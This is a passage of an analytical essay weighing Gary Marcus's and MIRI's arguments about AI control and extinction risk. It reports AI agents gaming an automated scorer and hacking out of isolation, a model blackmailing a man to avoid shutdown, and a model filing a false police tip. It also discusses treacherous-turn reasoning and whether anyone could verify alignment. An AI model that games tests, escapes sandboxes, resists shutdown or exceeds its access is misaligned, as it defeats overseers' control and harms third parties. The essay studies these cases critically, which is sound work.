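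Present failures are mainly relevant to step 3. They suggest that developers often fail to give a system the aims they intended, but they provide little evidence about how fast AI will improve or how much damage a superintelligence could do. Suppose someone gives each of the first four steps an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold. The chance of all four is 0.8^4, or about 41%. If this person then raises step 3 to 95% because of the memo, the chance of all four rises to 49%. Someone who gives step 1 only 5% but agrees about the rest would go from 2.6% to 3.0%. These numbers are invented, but they show how two people can accept the same evidence about control and still disagree widely about how likely extinction is.

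MIRI's case for step 1 relies on the board game Go, in which AI went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best within a year. Go may be a misleading example because a program can learn from millions of games with a clear winner. METR found that language models are still weaker on work that takes judgement.

Speed affects step 3 too. A commenter on the forum version of *The Problem* objected that MIRI's conclusions effectively depend on a very fast takeoff, a jump from roughly human ability to far beyond it. With several years of nearly human-level AI, researchers might learn to correct its aims before it became too powerful. Belrose and Pope, who think AI is easy to control, expect each controllable generation to help control the next. *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* replies that overseeing a superhuman system takes another superhuman system.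 If so, extra years help only if people can first build one such system they can trust, and nobody has shown how to do that.

### Whether models have aims

Marcus warns against treating models as people. He writes that Guinzburg's chatbot was only predicting text, so it was not being dishonest. He also holds that no language model "wants" to kill anyone, though it can give instructions that would be deadly if followed. MIRI, by contrast, describes models that act "in the service of goals" and quotes Lynch and colleagues' observation that the models reasoned their way to harmful acts.

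The statistician Cosma Shalizi and the political scientist Henry Farrell develop the imitation view further. In *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture*, Shalizi compares language models with the singers of oral epics, who recombined stock characters and situations at each performance instead of memorising their poems. On this account, an agent is a vast body of human writing that can also act out its stories in the world. A model that blackmails the man about to shut it down could be following a familiar plot.

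In the July break-in, hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool an automated scorer. Imitation explains this less well than it explains a single dramatic scene, because the break-in does not follow a familiar plot. One would expect such behavior if training had rewarded high scores however an agent obtained them. Paul Christiano, who helped to invent RLHF and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, drew roughly this conclusion in lectures late in 2026. He thinks that present training produces models that "want high scores", and that penalties for cheating sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*).

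Marcus's phrase "predicting text" describes a base model well, but it leaves out what reinforcement learning adds. Developers reward agents for results, and OpenAI found that cheating became more common as that training went on. Whether to say that these agents want something is partly a question of words, and a company whose agents keep looking for ways around a rule has much the same problem either way.

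The difference matters more for MIRI's second step. A superintelligence that wipes out humanity would presumably need a goal that lasts from one situation to the next. The July agents pursued a passing score on a particular test, and Christiano himself notes that they lacked any ambition to take over. So the evidence supports aims within a task, which is more than Marcus allows, but it doesn't show the lasting goals that MIRI's argument requires. Researchers could test for such goals by giving the same agent a series of unrelated jobs and checking whether it ever sacrifices one of them for something it could gain only in another.

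### Whether danger grows with access or with intelligence

Marcus thinks an unreliable program becomes dangerous when people connect it to things that matter. He would expect a much more intelligent model with no such connections to be fairly safe. MIRI expects a sufficiently intelligent system to gain access on its own, because a system that surpasses people at science and military strategy could find ways around any restriction they set.

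Some of the 2026 incidents support Marcus and others support MIRI. Claude Haiku 4.5 needed very little skill to send the police a false tip about a murder, because Anthropic had let it fill in forms on real websites. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, were not supposed to have internet access but were skilled enough to get it by hacking. MIRI would predict this, although OpenAI's poor isolation made the hacking much easier.

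Developers could test this by placing successive models in the same well-sealed environment and recording how often they get out. If the rate stays near zero as the models improve, limiting access is a dependable safeguard, at least up to the level of the best model tested. If the rate climbs, the safeguard is temporary. Results from a single badly built environment, like the one in July, can't show which is true.

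### A different kind of AI or a halt

Marcus wants to replace language models with systems that are about as powerful but more transparent and easier to instruct. He admits that few people will fund them while language models bring in the money. A larger difficulty is that nobody has built such a system, so we can only hope it would behave better. As Millière pointed out, a new design is not guaranteed to do so.

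MIRI wants to delay superintelligence for as long as necessary. This does not rule out Marcus's solution, because MIRI's prediction of extinction applies to present methods and understanding. But a new design as powerful as the old one would worry MIRI just as much until people could tell what its goals were, and research on that design could bring superintelligence closer.

By the autumn of 2026, Marcus and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) were both calling for governments to intervene, but their similar-sounding proposals addressed different dangers. Marcus's recall would take today's agents, his main concern, off the market while companies went on training the stronger ones that most worried MIRI. MIRI's halt would stop that training but could leave today's agents on sale.

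A halt would be harder to put into practice, because every country able to build such systems would have to join. Marcus wrote in 2025 that there was "zero chance" of slowing the race. That now looks too confident, because, as MIRI notes, heads of AI companies and more than a thousand employees have since called for a possible slowdown. But none of them can impose one on a rival country, and they are calling for much less than the halt MIRI wants.

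### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor, who treat AI as a controllable tool in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), agree that AI agents are unreliable but are much less alarmed. In their view, unreliability slows adoption because customers will not trust an undependable agent with important work, and the delay gives companies and regulators time to apply ordinary safeguards. The faults that Marcus and MIRI list would then partly protect people from the dangers that Marcus and MIRI fear.

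The July break-in is a serious problem for this view, because no customer had adopted anything and it harmed a company that had not agreed to take part. Customers also do not always wait. Marcus notes that a system of agents called OpenClaw became very popular in February 2026 while he was warning that it was a disaster waiting to happen. He thinks companies pressed on because agents process far more text than chatbots and so earn more revenue.

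Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that ordinary safeguards would have prevented the break-in. OpenAI had left out instructions and checks that it used in its own products, and had ignored an alert. This is a good reply to MIRI, because fixing the July failure did not require a breakthrough. It is a weaker reason for calm, because safeguards work only if companies use them. David Robinson, the former OpenAI employee who resigned over safety, told the journalist Ezra Klein that the industry still operates too much like a start-up. In the passage Marcus quotes, Robinson added that the industry's controls and backups are "nowhere near" what the world expects of a nuclear power station.

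### Whether anyone could verify alignment

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, thinks that all such repairs miss the point. In Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (2025), he calls alignment "a fool's errand". A model can meet an unlimited variety of situations, and researchers can test only a tiny share of them. He asks readers to compare two rules that a model might have learned:

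- Tell people the truth.
- Tell people the truth until gaining power over humanity at a certain date, then lie.

Every test before that date gives the same result under both rules, so none of them can show which rule the model has learned. Arvan says research into a model's internal workings has the same limitation, because it also covers only some situations.

Marcus is right that testing cannot cover every prompt, although he overstates how many there are. A real model accepts prompts only up to a certain length, so the number of possible prompts is finite, but it is far more than any testing programme could cover. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^1000 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, which is a 1 followed by 5,000 zeros.

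But Arvan's argument would also give us reason to distrust every bridge. A bridge that has stood for a century fits the rule "stand until next Tuesday, then fall", and engineers are right not to worry about that. Two rules can fit the evidence equally well without being equally likely. Under Bayes' rule, a test that both rules pass leaves the odds between them unchanged, so if the honest rule was a thousand times as likely as the treacherous one before testing, it still is afterwards. Arvan's argument does not address how likely training is to produce the treacherous rule, which is the important question.

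Knowing how a system works can help predict how it will behave. Engineers trust bridges partly because they understand steel. Similarly, a model that changed its behaviour on a certain date would need some internal way to keep track of dates. Anthropic's researchers concede that current methods for finding such mechanisms are incomplete, but these methods can still provide some evidence.

Arvan's own remedy has the same weakness. He wants to control AI the way societies control people, through police, military and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad. But a person or machine that obeys the law today may also be waiting for a better opportunity to break it, so by his standard nobody could verify that deterrence was working either. Societies still rely on deterrence because they don't require proof that it works.

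The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy also believes that the control problem has no complete solution. But in a passage quoted by Berlinski in *Is the AI control problem insoluble?*, he says that people can make AI safer in proportion to their efforts. He doubts that this will be enough where humanity's survival is at stake, but the added safety is plainly worth having for chatbots and most agents.

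A narrower version of Arvan's point is sound. No model has had enough power over critical infrastructure to defy everyone, so no test has shown how a model with that much power would behave. The developers of the CoinRun program didn't learn that it was ignoring the coin until they moved the coin, and nobody can safely run the equivalent experiment by giving a model real power.

### What agreement between opponents is worth

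When people who disagree about nearly everything reach the same conclusion, their agreement is stronger evidence if they reached it separately. Suppose a piece of evidence is four times as likely if developers lack control as if they have it. Starting from even odds, one such piece raises the probability that they lack control to 80%, and two independent pieces raise it to 16/17, or about 94%. Two people relying on the same study are describing one piece of evidence, so the probability stays at 80%.

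Marcus and MIRI are much closer to the second situation. They quote the same sentence from the same Anthropic study, and both rely on press reports and posts about Grok. Marcus also cites Arvan's list of AI failures with approval, and with this much overlap, the three can't be counted as three independent sources.

A finding that developers cannot control their models helps both Marcus, who wants to show that language models are a dead end, and MIRI, which wants to show that stronger ones would be deadly. So neither has much reason to look for faults in it. For example, the limits of the blackmail study are easier to find in Anthropic's own account than in MIRI's memo.

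The agreement between Marcus and MIRI is more informative when the evidence is awkward for one of them. Models that plot blackmail look more capable than Marcus usually says they are, and he could have dismissed the study as a staged story. Instead, he accepted that it showed a failure of control, while denying that the models wanted anything. This suggests that one can conclude AI systems are hard to control without believing that they have aims, which makes the conclusion a little better supported than it would be by MIRI's argument alone.

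Admissions from developers deserve more weight because developers have the most to lose by making them. OpenAI attributed the July break-in to a failure of its models' alignment as well as to weak security, although blaming security alone would have been easier to explain to customers. It also had transcripts that neither Marcus nor MIRI had seen when they first made their case.
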